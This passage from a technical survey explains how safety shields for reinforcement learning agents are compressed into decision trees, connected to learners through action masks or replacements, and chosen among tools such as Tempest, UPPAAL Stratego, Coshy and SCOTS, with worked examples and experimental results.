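saveStrategy("/shield.json", shield)

strategy compact_shield = loadStrategy("/compact.json")
```

An agent that learns "under compact_shield" has exactly the same choices as under the original shield.

### Exact trees for Stratego's strategies

Ashok and colleagues addressed a similar problem for Stratego, which outputs strategies as long lists. Their extension, Stratego+, uses a standard machine learning method to train a decision tree on the list. At each step, the method picks the question that best separates states with different actions.

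Stratego+ allows an action in a leaf of the decision tree only if that action is allowed in every state in the leaf. In ordinary machine learning, splitting stops before the tree fits its data perfectly, and each leaf takes the majority label. If a leaf contained ten states, with braking allowed in all ten but keeping the speed allowed in only eight, a majority vote would allow both actions, although keeping the speed is unsafe in two of the states. To reproduce a strategy exactly, Stratego+ keeps splitting until all the states in each leaf have the same allowed actions.

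Ashok and colleagues compared such trees with BDDs on three systems. They built each BDD 40 times with random starting orders for the variables, because the order affects the size:

| System | Entries in Stratego's list | Entries that involve a decision | BDD nodes | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5,931,154 | 304,752 | 3,470 to 4,742 | 2,713 |
| Two water tanks | 23,182 | 23,182 | 65 to 91 | 1 |
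| Heating for two rooms | 1,924,708 | 509,715 | 16,370 to 25,909 | 487 |

For cruise control, leaving out the entries that involve no choice shortens the list by a factor of 19. The tree for the tanks has a single node because the strategy always takes the same action. The BDDs did not reduce to a single node because they must also define an output for bit patterns that represent no real state, which the tree does not have to cover. Building one BDD took about ten times as long as learning a tree.

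All these sizes are for strategies that Stratego had already optimised, with one action per state. A shield usually allows several actions per state, which may make its tree larger or smaller, so the figures do not show how well shields compress.

As with the ball, better questions helped more than a better algorithm. Ashok and colleagues hand-built a cruise-control tree with only 25 nodes. Some of its questions use physics formulas, such as one for the time the front car would need to brake to its lowest speed.

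### Smaller trees that drop allowed actions

Stratego+ can shrink a tree further by removing some of the safe actions. In "safe pruning", it merges two neighbouring leaves and keeps only the actions that both allow. If one allows only braking and the other allows braking or keeping the speed, the merged leaf allows only braking. Leaves with no action in common stay separate. The user can also set a minimum number of states below which the program stops splitting a leaf. Both methods remove actions, so they need a strategy that offers more than one action.

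A shield from a safety game stays safe after this pruning, because every remaining action still leads to a state in the winning region and every state there still has at least one action. However, the agent has fewer actions to choose from. In the braking car's tree, the first round of pruning merges "brake, keep" with "brake" at distances 3 to 5. A second round merges the result with the leaf for speed 0. The car may then only brake at these distances, so once it has stopped there, it can never move again.

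In the cruise-control experiment, Stratego learned a new strategy within each pruned one, and Ashok and colleagues recorded the total distance to the car in front, which should be low:

| Minimum states for a split | Rounds of pruning | Tree nodes | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,267 | 4,240 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,249 | 4,210 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,131 | 14,039 |

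One round of pruning removed over a third of the nodes and increased the distance by 38%. Between the last two rows, the tree shrank by only 9% but the distance more than tripled, presumably because pruning had removed an action that the car needed to follow closely. Users cannot predict such a jump from the number of nodes, so they have to train an agent under the pruned shield to measure how pruning affects the distance.

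For the heated rooms, one slightly smaller tree achieved a lower cost, 1,989 instead of 2,096. Ashok and colleagues suspect that fewer allowed actions made learning easier. But the difference is only 5%, and learning from random simulations could produce it by chance.

Pruning a probabilistic shield, however, can make its computed risks too low. Tempest computes the risk of an action on the assumption that the agent can take the safest actions afterwards, but pruning may remove one of those and leave a riskier action that also meets the threshold. A shield with a threshold of 0 does not have this problem, because none of its allowed actions has any risk. For any other threshold, the user should compress the shield exactly or recompute the risks after pruning.

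Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) developed the tree-learning approach into a general tool, *dtControl*. It reads controllers from SCOTS and Stratego, and version 2.0 added support for Storm and PRISM. dtControl can keep every allowed action or choose one action per state while it builds the tree. With the second option, five of its ten case studies needed fewer than ten decision nodes. Such a tree can control a machine safely, but it cannot serve as a shield for a learning agent because it leaves the agent no choice of action. The same applies to the schedulers that Storm exports.

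## Connecting the shield to a learning agent

A shield stored as a table or tree protects an agent only if a program looks up the current state in it at every training step. This program sits between the agent and the environment, and a mistake in it can make a correct shield useless.

### One training step

Suppose each square of the braking car's road is 1 metre long, and the car must always stay at least 1 metre away from the obstacle. The state d = 5 then covers all distances from 5 metres up to, but not including, 6 metres. The crash state, d = 0, covers everything below 1 metre. With the shield from the worst-case game, one step of training goes like this:

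1. The environment returns an observation: distance 5.6 metres, speed 1, battery charge 80%.
2. A translation function converts the observation into a state of the model. It drops the battery charge, which does not affect safety, and returns d = 5 and v = 1.
3. The program looks up this state in the shield and finds "brake, keep".
4. A pre-shield turns this entry into an action mask, a list with a yes or no for each action. Here the mask is yes for braking, yes for keeping speed and no for accelerating, and the agent picks one of the first two. With a post-shield, the agent chooses freely, but if it picks "accelerate", the program sends "brake" to the environment instead.
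5. The environment carries out the action. If the car keeps its speed, it moves to 4.6 metres, or to 3.6 if it slips, and the agent receives a reward.
6. The learning algorithm updates the policy, using the old observation, the action, the reward and the new observation.

Only the shield uses the translated state. The agent learns from the full observation, so it can still learn to drive more gently when the battery is low.

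### Why masks need a suitable algorithm

An ordinary learning algorithm assumes that every action is available in every state. It has no input for a mask, so it would keep choosing blocked actions. Pranger and Könighofer therefore require a "maskable" algorithm for pre-shields, and in their experiments they use MaskablePPO. This is a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method in which a neural network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

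probability of a = e^score(a) / (sum of e^score over all actions)

If the scores for braking, keeping speed and accelerating are 1, 1 and 2, the probabilities are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. MaskablePPO replaces the score of a blocked action with a very large negative number. If the mask blocks accelerating, its probability drops to 0 and the other two rise to 0.5 each.

The policy update must also use the mask. PPO compares the probability of a recorded action under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and limits how much the two can differ. If the update ignored the mask, it would use a probability of 0.21 for an action that the agent took with probability 0.5.

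Q-learning has a similar problem. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for every state and action, and after each step it applies

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, α the learning rate and γ a factor that discounts later rewards. The maximum must cover only the actions a′ that the shield allows in s′. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and every step costs the car 1 point. The agent never tries a blocked action, so that action's estimate stays at 0 while the others become negative. A maximum over all actions would then pick the blocked one, and the agent would head for states where it expects to do something the shield will never permit.

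### What the agent learns from a replaced action

Pranger and Könighofer say post-shielding works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, because the agent can treat the shield as part of the environment. The agent's actions still have to correspond to those in the model. If the agent outputs a continuous braking force, for example, the user has to decide which forces count as "brake".

They also warn that replaced actions can bias learning. Suppose the agent chooses to accelerate at 5.6 metres and the shield makes the car brake. If the algorithm records "accelerate", the agent learns that accelerating here slows the car down. This is true while the shield is active, but the agent does not learn to avoid the action and would be dangerous without the shield. A neural network also has to learn that the same action slows the car at 5.9 metres and speeds it up at 6.

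The program could record "brake" instead. This works for Q-learning, which can learn from actions the agent did not choose, but not for PPO, whose update assumes that the agent's own policy produced every recorded action.

### A rounding error that causes a crash

The translation function is easy to get wrong. A programmer might round the distance to the nearest metre instead of rounding down, so that 5.6 becomes 6. At d = 6 and speed 1, the shield allows the car to accelerate. If the car then slips, it moves 3 metres and is 2.6 metres from the obstacle at speed 2. If it slips again while braking, it moves 2 metres instead of 1, which leaves it 0.6 metres from the obstacle. This counts as a crash, even though the model, the solver and the table are all correct.

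Comparing the car's movements with the model would not reveal the mistake, because the model contains both moves between the rounded distances, from 6 to 3 and from 3 to 1. The only sign is that the car has crashed while the translated state, d = 1, is safe.

The safety proof also depends on this function. The theorem of Brorholt and colleagues covers a controller that looks up the cell containing the real state. Their cells include the lower edge but not the upper one, so with 1-metre cells starting at 0, the function should round down. SCOTS places its grid points at the centres of the cells, so there the function should choose the nearest grid point. Copying a translation function from one tool to the other can therefore make the shield unsafe.

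Measurement errors require a further margin. If the car's sensor can be wrong by 0.2 metres, the real distance may be only 5.9 metres when the reading is 6.1. The translation function should subtract 0.2 before rounding down, because a shorter distance never permits more actions in this shield.

The observation sometimes lacks information the model needs. For the hot-water tank, the translation function has to track the time since the valve last moved and reset it at the start of every episode.

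### What each tool leaves to the user

| Route | Learning algorithms | Work left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| tempestpy | maskable ones with a pre-shield, any with a post-shield | model, query, threshold, translation function |
| stormpy | the same, through the user's own code | all of the above, plus risk calculation, lookup and mask |
| UPPAAL Stratego | built-in learners or an external library | model and queries |
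| SCOTS | whatever the user connects to its C++ or MATLAB code | C++ program, mask or replacement, training loop |

### tempestpy

Before 2026, Tempest's users had to parse its output table and write all the connecting code themselves. The Python library tempestpy, which Pranger and Könighofer built as an extension of stormpy, automates most of this work. It follows Gymnasium, a standard interface in which every environment has a `reset` function that starts an episode and a `step` function that carries out an action. A wrapper is code around an environment that offers the same functions and can change their inputs and outputs.

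A "shield factory" takes a PRISM model and a query and computes the risk of every action once, before training. For the car, with the call names that Pranger, in *TempestPy*, uses, the code looks like this:

```
import math
import stormpy.shielding as shielding

factory = shielding.ShieldFactory(
    model_path="car.prism",
    property_str='Pmin=? [ F<=20 "crash" ]',
)
config = shielding.ShieldConfig(threshold=0.05)
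shield = factory.compute(config)

def translate(observation):
    return {"d": math.floor(observation["distance"]),
            "v": observation["speed"]}
```

The translation function returns a value for every variable of the PRISM model. The user then wraps the environment in "PreShieldWrapper", which provides the action mask, or "PostShieldWrapper", which replaces blocked actions.

The library makes it much easier to connect a shield, but installing it takes some effort because users need Python 3.10 or newer and have to compile Tempest from source code first. The interface may still be changing, since the last function is named "build" in the 2026 paper and "compute" in the software's instructions.

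### Writing the connection with stormpy

stormpy is easier to install. Junges and Volk, in *Stormpy*, provide release files on Python's public package index and a version that runs in the browser. The user has to compute the risks with the loop from the Storm section and store the allowed actions under readable names. The remaining code can be short:

```
class CarShield(gymnasium.Wrapper):
    def reset(self, **options):
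        self.obs, info = self.env.reset(**options)
        return self.obs, info

    def step(self, action):
        result = self.env.step(action)
        self.obs = result[0]
        return result

    def action_masks(self):
        distance, speed = self.obs
        state = (math.floor(distance), int(speed))
        return [a in allowed[state]
                for a in ("brake", "keep", "accelerate")]
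```

MaskablePPO calls "action_masks" before the agent chooses each action. The order of the names in the last line has to match how the agent numbers its actions. If the environment treats action 0 as accelerating, this mask permits the wrong action.

The user also has to program the fallback for states in which no action meets the threshold, whereas tempestpy applies one automatically. Writing the code by hand lets the user choose the rule, for instance the risk-ratio rule of Jansen and colleagues instead of a fixed threshold.

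### Learning inside Stratego

UPPAAL Stratego needs no connecting code during training because the agent learns from simulations of the UPPAAL model. The shield and the learner read the same variables, so they need no translation function. Adding "under shield" to a learning query has the same effect as a mask.

*Uppaal Coshy* goes through the whole sequence for the bouncing ball. An agent that only minimised the number of hits learned never to hit the ball, and the ball stopped in all 10,000 test runs. An agent that chose randomly under the shield kept the ball bouncing but hit it more often than necessary. An agent that learned under the shield needed about 34.6 hits in 120 seconds and stayed safe in every test run. In a closely related model, Brorholt and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty instead of a shield, and it used about 48 hits and was still unsafe. The two agents were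 trained differently, so the gap may have other causes, but a shield clearly need not make an agent less efficient.

Stratego's learners include Q-learning and M-learning. Both handle continuous variables, which give infinitely many states, by dividing the state space into regions. They keep a running average and spread of the costs in each region, and split a region when statistical tests suggest that its parts differ. Q-learning updates its estimates directly from the simulated steps. M-learning first estimates how likely each action is to lead from one region to another, then calculates the costs from these estimates.

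Aalborg University announced both methods in the release notes for an earlier version, along with the option to save learned strategies as JSON. A header in the file describes how its entries relate to the system's variables. That version could not yet load strategies or save those computed by Tiga. The current version has commands for both, and the saving example in UPPAAL's documentation uses a permissive safe strategy.

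A user could use a saved shield to train an agent outside UPPAAL, for example with MaskablePPO. The user would have to write a program to read the file and would again need a translation function. The same applies to a learned strategy that controls a real machine, because the machine's sensors do not return UPPAAL variables.

Other algorithms can run within Stratego. Gu and colleagues used a version that calls external libraries for learning. Their library receives simulated runs that record the action and reward in each state, learns a plan from them, and uses this plan in the next round of simulations. Since the algorithm is in a separate library, users can replace it without changing Stratego. In *Solving Euclidean Markov Decision Processes with Neural Networks*, Eilertsen (2021) added a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table.

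### Connecting SCOTS

SCOTS has no learner and no Gymnasium wrapper. It is mainly a C++ tool with what Rungger and Zamani call "a small MATLAB interface". The user can load a saved controller in either language and look up the safe inputs for the current state. For MATLAB, the user first has to compile the file mexStaticController, according to Rungger. SCOTS's example programs, such as the vehicle in the maze, simulate a finished controller in a loop. To train an agent, the user would replace the loop's rule for picking an input with the learning algorithm.

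For the continuous car in the SCOTS section, a typical query might return −2 and −1 as the safe accelerations. The user can turn this list into a mask over the five accelerations in the grid. If the agent can output any real number, a post-shield can replace its output with the nearest safe value. It must replace even −1.5, which lies between two safe values, because SCOTS has checked only the inputs in the grid. An agent written in Python would need an extra layer of code to call the C++ functions.

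The training loop must also keep to the shield's half-second steps. If the learning algorithm sometimes takes 0.7 seconds to respond, the car keeps its old acceleration for too long, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Shielding during training or only afterwards

In the Tempest papers, a post-shield can also correct actions during training, but Brorholt and colleagues use "post-shield" only for a shield that starts working after training. Their comparison of pre-shields and post-shields is therefore about when to start shielding, and doesn't show whether masking actions is better than replacing them.

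They compared the two on the cruise-control model, where the car should follow closely. One agent learned under the shield. Another learned without it, with a penalty of 10 for each safety violation, and received the shield only when its training was over. If several safe actions were available when the shield intervened, it picked one at random. They also tried three ways of choosing the replacement more carefully, each of which took another 4,000 episodes of learning:

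| Use of the shield | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of training | 6,912 | not applicable |
| After training, random replacement | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| After training, replacement with low cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| After training, replacement that avoids further interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training, the agent's own favourite among the safe actions | 11,493 | 14.55 |

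Training under the shield reduced the cost by 39%, far more than any choice of replacement did. This is probably because an agent trained without a shield learns a plan that depends on unsafe actions, such as driving very close to the car in front. When the shield later blocks these actions, the rest of the plan no longer fits what the agent actually does. An agent trained under the shield looks for the best permitted plan. Brorholt and colleagues found the same tendency in their other test systems. The ball's strategy was also simpler and took less time to learn.

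The last row is evidence against one of the replacements suggested in the Tempest section, the safe action with the highest Q-value. It led to slightly higher costs and more interventions than a random choice, probably because the Q-values are based on the assumption that the agent can continue its unsafe plan after the current step. The difference in cost is only 1%, however, so it may be due to chance.

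Late shielding also leaves the agent unprotected while it learns, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine. On the other hand, an agent trained with a mask never tries the blocked actions and does not learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### Experiments in MiniGridSafe

MiniGrid is a popular library of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. Pranger and Könighofer extended it to MiniGridSafe, which adds slippery tiles, "sticky" actions that may repeat, and other moving figures. Each figure follows a list of tasks, such as going to a certain square, moving at random or following the agent.

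Their first experiment is the lava crossing from the Tempest section, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and five runs for each setting. On a slippery tile, the agent slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on how the tile tilts. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. The shielded agents learned with MaskablePPO and the unshielded ones with ordinary PPO.

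Each threshold in effect sets a minimum distance from the lava. An action that leads to the lava only after two slips in a row has a risk of about 0.01, and one that needs three slips has a risk of about 0.001, so lowering the threshold tenfold keeps the agent roughly one more row of tiles away. Shielded agents still had a few accidents at both thresholds, whereas unshielded agents kept falling into the lava until the end of training.

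In the second experiment, the agent had to avoid a patrolling adversary. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for getting caught and −0.01 for every step. The shield had a threshold of 0, so it allowed only actions after which the agent could still avoid the adversary, whatever the adversary did. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agents never learned to avoid it, and their rewards stayed low. The step penalty may have contributed to this, since taking 100 steps lowers the total reward as much as getting caught.

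A shield can also make the task impossible. TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025) requires students to design a lava world and choose a horizon below 30 steps and a threshold with which the shield keeps the agent from reaching the goal. They must also find settings that keep the agent out of the lava. If the only route runs along a slippery edge, a shield with a strict threshold blocks it, and more training will not help. The software draws a map of the shield that shows this before training. Yellow squares have some blocked actions, and orange squares have only fallback actions left. Students receive all the programs in a ready-made package, so they do not have to compile Tempest.

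### Where the PRISM models come from

In MiniGridSafe, the function "write_prism" generates the model, so the user does not have to write one. This is possible because a MiniGridSafe world consists of a list of objects whose effects the library knows. The program turns walls into limits on movement, lava into a label and slippery tiles into commands with probabilities. In simplified form, a row of tiles that tilt south towards lava might become

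```
formula slippery = x>=2 & x<=5 & y=3;
label "AgentLava" = x>=2 & x<=5 & y=4;

[Agent_Move_East] slippery -> 0.9 : (x'=x+1)
                            + 0.1 : (y'=y+1);
```

The program writes a stochastic game if the world contains an adversary, and an MDP otherwise. The environment and the model come from the same description and use the same squares, so the user does not need to write a translation function either. This removes the risk of a rounding error like the car's, provided the generator has no bugs.

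The same method does not work for an arbitrary Gymnasium environment. Its "step" function can contain any Python code, including calls to a physics simulator. A program can run this function and observe one outcome at a time, but this does not directly reveal all possible outcomes and their probabilities. The state may also be continuous or include variables that never appear in the observation. Someone who understands the environment then has to decide which variables matter for safety and write a finite model and a translation function.

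Pranger and Könighofer accept that modelling remains the main obstacle for users. They plan automatic translations for two more libraries, Isaac Lab for robots and PettingZoo for environments with several agents. Robots will probably be much harder to model than grid worlds because their joints move continuously.

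## Which environments and safety requirements each tool can handle

Before building a model, a user has to check that some tool accepts both the environment and the safety requirement. Coshy has its own row because it works differently from the rest of UPPAAL:

| Tool | Input | Time and state | Chance | Opponent | Requirements | Basis of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | PRISM, JANI or Python | steps or continuous time; finite states | exact probabilities | none | PCTL, linear temporal logic | computed probabilities; the user builds the shield |
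| Tempest | PRISM and PRISM-games | steps; finite states | exact probabilities | worst case, players take turns | PCTL, rPATL, long-run averages | computed risk of each decision |
| Stratego with Tiga | UPPAAL timed games | clocks; finite locations and whole numbers | every outcome counts as possible | worst case | avoid bad states, or reach a goal | proof for all behaviour in the model |
| Coshy | UPPAAL models with differential equations and C code | continuous time; grid cells | every outcome seen in simulation counts as possible | simulated as random behaviour | avoid bad states | simulations and a statistical test |
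| SCOTS | C++ program with a differential equation | fixed sampling times; grid cells | bounded disturbances, worst case | only as a disturbance | stay in a set, or reach one | proof from the growth bound, apart from rounding |

### Turning a deadline into forbidden states

All five tools can work with a list of forbidden states, but many requirements concern the timing of events. Suppose the braking car must stop within three steps after an alarm. Its distance and speed do not show whether an alarm has sounded, so the modeller adds a counter that does:

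```
const double alarm = 0.01;

module deadline
  k : [0..4] init 4;   // 4: no alarm; 3 to 0: steps left

  [brake] k=4 | v=0       -> 1-alarm : (k'=4) + alarm : (k'=3);
  [brake] k>0 & k<4 & v>0 -> (k'=k-1);
  [brake] k=0 & v>0       -> true;
endmodule

label "late" = (k=0 & v>0);
```

The modeller repeats the three commands for "keep" and "accelerate". An alarm sets k to 3, and k falls by 1 each step until the car stops. A second alarm during the countdown needs no second counter, because a car that stops in time for the first alarm also stops in time for the second. The requirement is now just a list of forbidden states, "crash" and "late".

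The car can lose one unit of speed per step, so after an alarm its speed must not exceed the number of steps left. At speed 2 with three steps left, it may keep its speed for one more step, but then it has to brake.

If the deadline were one step, a worst-case shield would never allow speed 2, because an alarm could sound at any moment. A probabilistic shield could still allow it, because with plenty of road ahead, accelerating to speed 2 would have a risk of 0.01, the probability that the alarm sounds during that step.

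The counter has five values, so the car's 30 non-crash states become at most 150. A deadline of n steps needs n + 2 values. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and has 30 seconds to stop, n is 300 and the model can grow 302-fold. With separate deadlines, the numbers of counter values multiply, so three alarms with three steps each need 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the same method works for any safety property, including the one for the hot-water tank's valve.

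In a timed game, a clock z that the alarm resets can replace the counter:

```
strategy safe = control: A[] not (Alarm.Pending && z > 3)
```

When a clock measures the deadline, a Tiga model has the same number of locations for a deadline of 3 seconds as for one of 300, although Tiga may have to store more zones. In Coshy, the clock has to be a dimension of the grid, because otherwise it would be 0 at the start of every simulation and the deadline would never expire. In SCOTS, the user has to add a counter for the deadline to the finite model.

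### Goals without a deadline

"The drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" is a safety requirement, because the drone has violated it if it hasn't arrived after 30 minutes. "The drone must eventually reach its target" is a liveness requirement, because no finite flight can prove a violation when the drone might still arrive later.

None of the five tools computes a shield for liveness requirements in general. Storm, Tiga and SCOTS can find strategies that reach a goal, but not the full set of allowed actions that a shield needs.

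A safety shield can help with such goals indirectly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a shield that keeps the agent out of states from which it cannot reach the goal, for example by preventing the drone from draining its battery before it arrives. The agent could still circle forever with a full battery, so they also assume that it learns ε-greedily, taking a random action with a small probability ε at every step. It then eventually tries every route the shield allows.

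"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose the agent has three actions, ε is 0.1, and the goal requires five particular actions in a row that the agent has not learned to prefer. Each has a probability of 0.1/3, or 1 in 30, so the sequence has a probability of about 1 in 24 million. The argument also fails once training ends and the agent stops exploring. A generous deadline is often the better requirement because any of the tools can handle it once the model contains a timer.

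### Shields from temporal logic formulas

Users who need general temporal logic can turn to reactive synthesis, the field where shields began. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) defines it as producing a system from a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), where the environment controls some of the propositions and the system controls the others. LTL adds operators such as "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The user writes only a formula, which must include any facts about how the environment behaves.

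Propositions in LTL are either true or false, so a rule about speeds or distances needs a manual division into ranges. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, remove this step by allowing comparisons between numbers in place of propositions. In their running example, the environment picks a whole number x at every step, the agent answers with a whole number y, and two rules apply:

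- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
- If x is 10 or more, y must be at most x.

The environment plays x = 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the agent answers y = 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four answers are allowed. In the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because x is now 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10, the only allowed answer.

Although x can take infinitely many values, the synthesis program needs only three cases, based on which combinations of "y is above 9" and "y is at most x" the agent can make true. If x is 10 or more, at least one of the two must hold. If x is 9, exactly one must hold. If x is below 9, they can't both hold. The program solves a finite game with these cases, and at run time a solver finds a value for y. It can pick the safe value nearest to the agent's proposal. For example, if the agent proposes 25 when y has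 to lie between 10 and 20, the shield returns 20. In tests on 13 requirements, finding a replacement took about 0.16 milliseconds on average.

Rodríguez and colleagues describe two ways to build the shield. The first uses the winning region, as in a safety game, and leaves the agent as much freedom as possible, but the computation is slower and may never finish, especially for liveness requirements. The second starts from a single controller and can enforce liveness, but the agent's output must make the same comparisons true as the controller's. For example, if the controller always keeps y above 9 and the agent responds to x = 15 with y = 5, the shield would replace the 5 even though it breaks no rule.

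The method works for any kind of arithmetic in which a program can decide whether formulas of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, ..." are true. It does not handle probabilities, which Rodríguez and colleagues leave for future work. Each comparison can only use numbers from a single step, so a formula cannot directly state that the next distance equals the current distance minus the speed. This makes the method better suited to rules about an agent's outputs than to braking distances.

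### Environments that do not fit the models

**Hidden state.** Storm can analyse models with hidden state, but Tempest's shields assume that the agent knows the state. If sensor errors have a fixed limit, a safety margin is enough to account for them. If a whole object may be hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a van, the model has to allow for one appearing at any time.

**Simultaneous moves.** Tempest requires players to take turns, so the modeller has to decide who moves first. Suppose two cars meet head-on, each picks the north or south side of the road at the same moment, and they crash if they pick the same side. If the agent's car moves first in the model, the other driver can always copy it, and the risk of a crash is 1. If the agent's car moves second, the risk is 0. With simultaneous moves, the agent can limit the risk to 1/2 by choosing at random. Letting the opponent move second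 is the safe modelling choice, but it overestimates the risk. Even a tool that computed the risk as 1/2 could not enforce it with an ordinary shield, because a list of allowed actions cannot make the agent choose each side half the time.

**Continuous actions.** All five tools need a finite list of actions, except that the agent in a timed game can choose any real number as a waiting time. An agent with two continuous controls, such as steering and acceleration, has 441 actions if the user allows 21 values for each. Könighofer and colleagues mention a post-shield by Kochdumper and colleagues that avoids such a list. It encloses the reachable states of a nonlinear system in zonotopes, many-sided shapes that are easy to compute with.

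When the transition probabilities are unknown, the user can model the environment as a worst-case game, which needs no probabilities, or give Storm a range for each one. Storm 1.12.0 added checks of Markov chains with such ranges, and Storm 1.13.0 added step-limited checks of MDPs with them. A user who works with ranges has to build the shield without Tempest, because its shields need exact probabilities or an opponent. If the equations are unknown but a simulator exists as C code, Coshy can call it. The simulator must not keep data between calls, because Coshy can set only the model's variables to the values of a sample point. For robots whose behaviour is partly unknown, Könighofer and colleagues cite a Bayesian method by Fisac and colleagues.

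**Camera input.** None of the four tools can treat camera images as states, because a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^17,000 possible values. Another program has to extract the distance and speed from each image, and the shield's guarantee holds only while those estimates are right. If the program overlooks one obstacle in a thousand, the actual risk can exceed a shield's risk threshold of 0.0001.

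### Growth with the number of variables

On a grid with 100 cells per dimension, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. Coshy ran about 59,000 simulations per second for the bouncing ball. At the same speed, with two actions and three sample points per dimension, the computation would take this long:

| Variables | Cells | Simulations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 180,000 | 3 seconds |
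| 3 | 1 million | 54 million | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 100 million | 16 billion | 3 days |
| 5 | 10 billion | 4.9 trillion | 2.6 years |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 1.5 quadrillion | 780 years |

SCOTS simulates only the centre of each cell, but the box it uses to bound the reachable states touches more cells as the number of dimensions grows. If the box touches three cells in every dimension, each action has 3⁶ = 729 possible next cells in six dimensions. With 100 cells per dimension, two actions and 4 bytes per transition, the finite model would take up 5.8 petabytes. A robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁴ cells at the same resolution.

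A computer with a hundred times the speed and memory can handle about one more variable at most, so modellers gain more by describing the environment with fewer variables. For example, a model of two cars on a road might track both positions and both speeds. To prevent collisions, it can track the distance between the cars instead of their positions, which cuts the grid from 100 million cells to 1 million.

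### Two claims about probabilistic environments

Pranger and Könighofer write that, to the best of their knowledge, Tempest is "the only available shield-synthesis tool for probabilistic environments". *Uppaal Coshy*, which appeared a year earlier, describes Coshy as a shield tool for MDPs with continuous states and says it applies to "a richer class of models" than Tempest and Tiga do. Pranger and Könighofer cite the 2023 paper behind Coshy's method, but not Coshy itself.

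Both claims are defensible because the tools use probabilities differently. Tempest computes the risk of each action and compares it with a threshold. Coshy uses probabilities only to draw random outcomes in its simulations. It then treats every outcome drawn, however rare, as one the environment can choose at any time.

Suppose an action leads to a crash with probability 0.01 from every point in a cell, and the user accepts a risk of 0.05. Tempest allows the action. If Coshy simulates the action 20 times from each of nine sample points, it has an 84% chance of finding at least one crash and blocking the action. Now suppose the crash probability is 0.0001 and the user accepts no risk. Tempest blocks the action, but Coshy has a 98% chance of finding no crash and allowing it. Coshy can therefore be stricter or more lenient than the user wants, and it has no setting for an acceptable risk.

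Coshy accepts environments that Tempest cannot read, such as a bouncing ball with random losses of speed or a controller that acts at irregular times. But a user who wants to limit the probability of an accident still needs Tempest, or Storm and some programming.

### A slippery grid world

A grid world with known slip probabilities suits Tempest. Its states are already finite, and the user can choose how much risk to accept.

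Könighofer and colleagues show how much this choice matters with a drone that delivers packages between buildings. In each cell, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. They used Tempest to compute shields for the next 20 steps with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and also trained an agent without a shield.

The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, a narrow passage between the buildings with a fairly high risk of a crash. The agents with risk thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 also flew through the passage but kept slightly farther from the walls. The agent with a threshold of 0 flew all the way around and earned less reward. The two agents that were allowed some risk learned faster and earned more than the other two. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training.

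Tiga and Coshy treat every gust as possible, so they could produce only the strictest kind of shield here, which is the right kind for a drone that must never crash. With a threshold above 0, the modeller can no longer be certain that the drone won't crash, because small risks add up over many flights. The modeller also loses the detail inside each square, such as the drone's exact position and speed.

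### A voltage converter

A converter's current and voltage change continuously, so Tempest would first need a finite model, which is difficult to build. Suppose one state of the model is a cell covering voltages from 15.0 to 15.1, and an action raises the voltage by 0.05. The converter leaves the cell only if it starts in the upper half, so the probability of leaving is 0 or 1 depending on the starting point, and no single transition probability in an MDP is correct for the whole cell. The modeller could instead build a stochastic game in which an opponent picks the starting point and chance decides the rest, but would have to write a program to construct it.

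SCOTS and Coshy do this work themselves, and both have produced controllers for circuits of this kind. SCOTS is the better choice if the equation is smooth for each position of the switch and the user can bound all disturbances. In real converters, the equation changes abruptly when the current falls to zero, because a diode then blocks it. The safe range in the SCOTS example starts at a current of 1.15, so the current in the controlled circuit never reaches zero. SCOTS does not use the probability of a disturbance, so a large change in load that happens once a year restricts the controller as much as one that happens every second.

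Coshy is the practical choice if the load varies randomly without a known limit or the circuit has to operate near zero current, but the modeller then has to rely on tests instead of a proof. With either tool, the computation takes minutes because the grid has only two dimensions for the circuit itself.

### A car among other cars

Any tool that can model a worst-case opponent could be used for a car that follows one other car. Stratego gives a proof of safety if the modeller can describe the motion in whole numbers, as in the cruise-control example. Coshy does not need a whole-number model, but it gives no proof. Tempest suits a road where the probability of slipping is known but the probabilities of the other driver's actions are not.

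Adding cars quickly makes the model too large. Suppose the agent's car has 20 possible speeds, and each other car has 50 possible distances and 20 speeds. One other car gives 20,000 states, two give 20 million, and three give 20 billion.

Computing a separate shield for each neighbouring vehicle and allowing only the actions that all the shields permit can leave the controlled car with no allowed action. For example, if the car in front is close, its shield may allow only braking, while the shield for a truck close behind may allow only keeping the speed or accelerating. Each shield is correct for its own pair of vehicles, but no action satisfies both.

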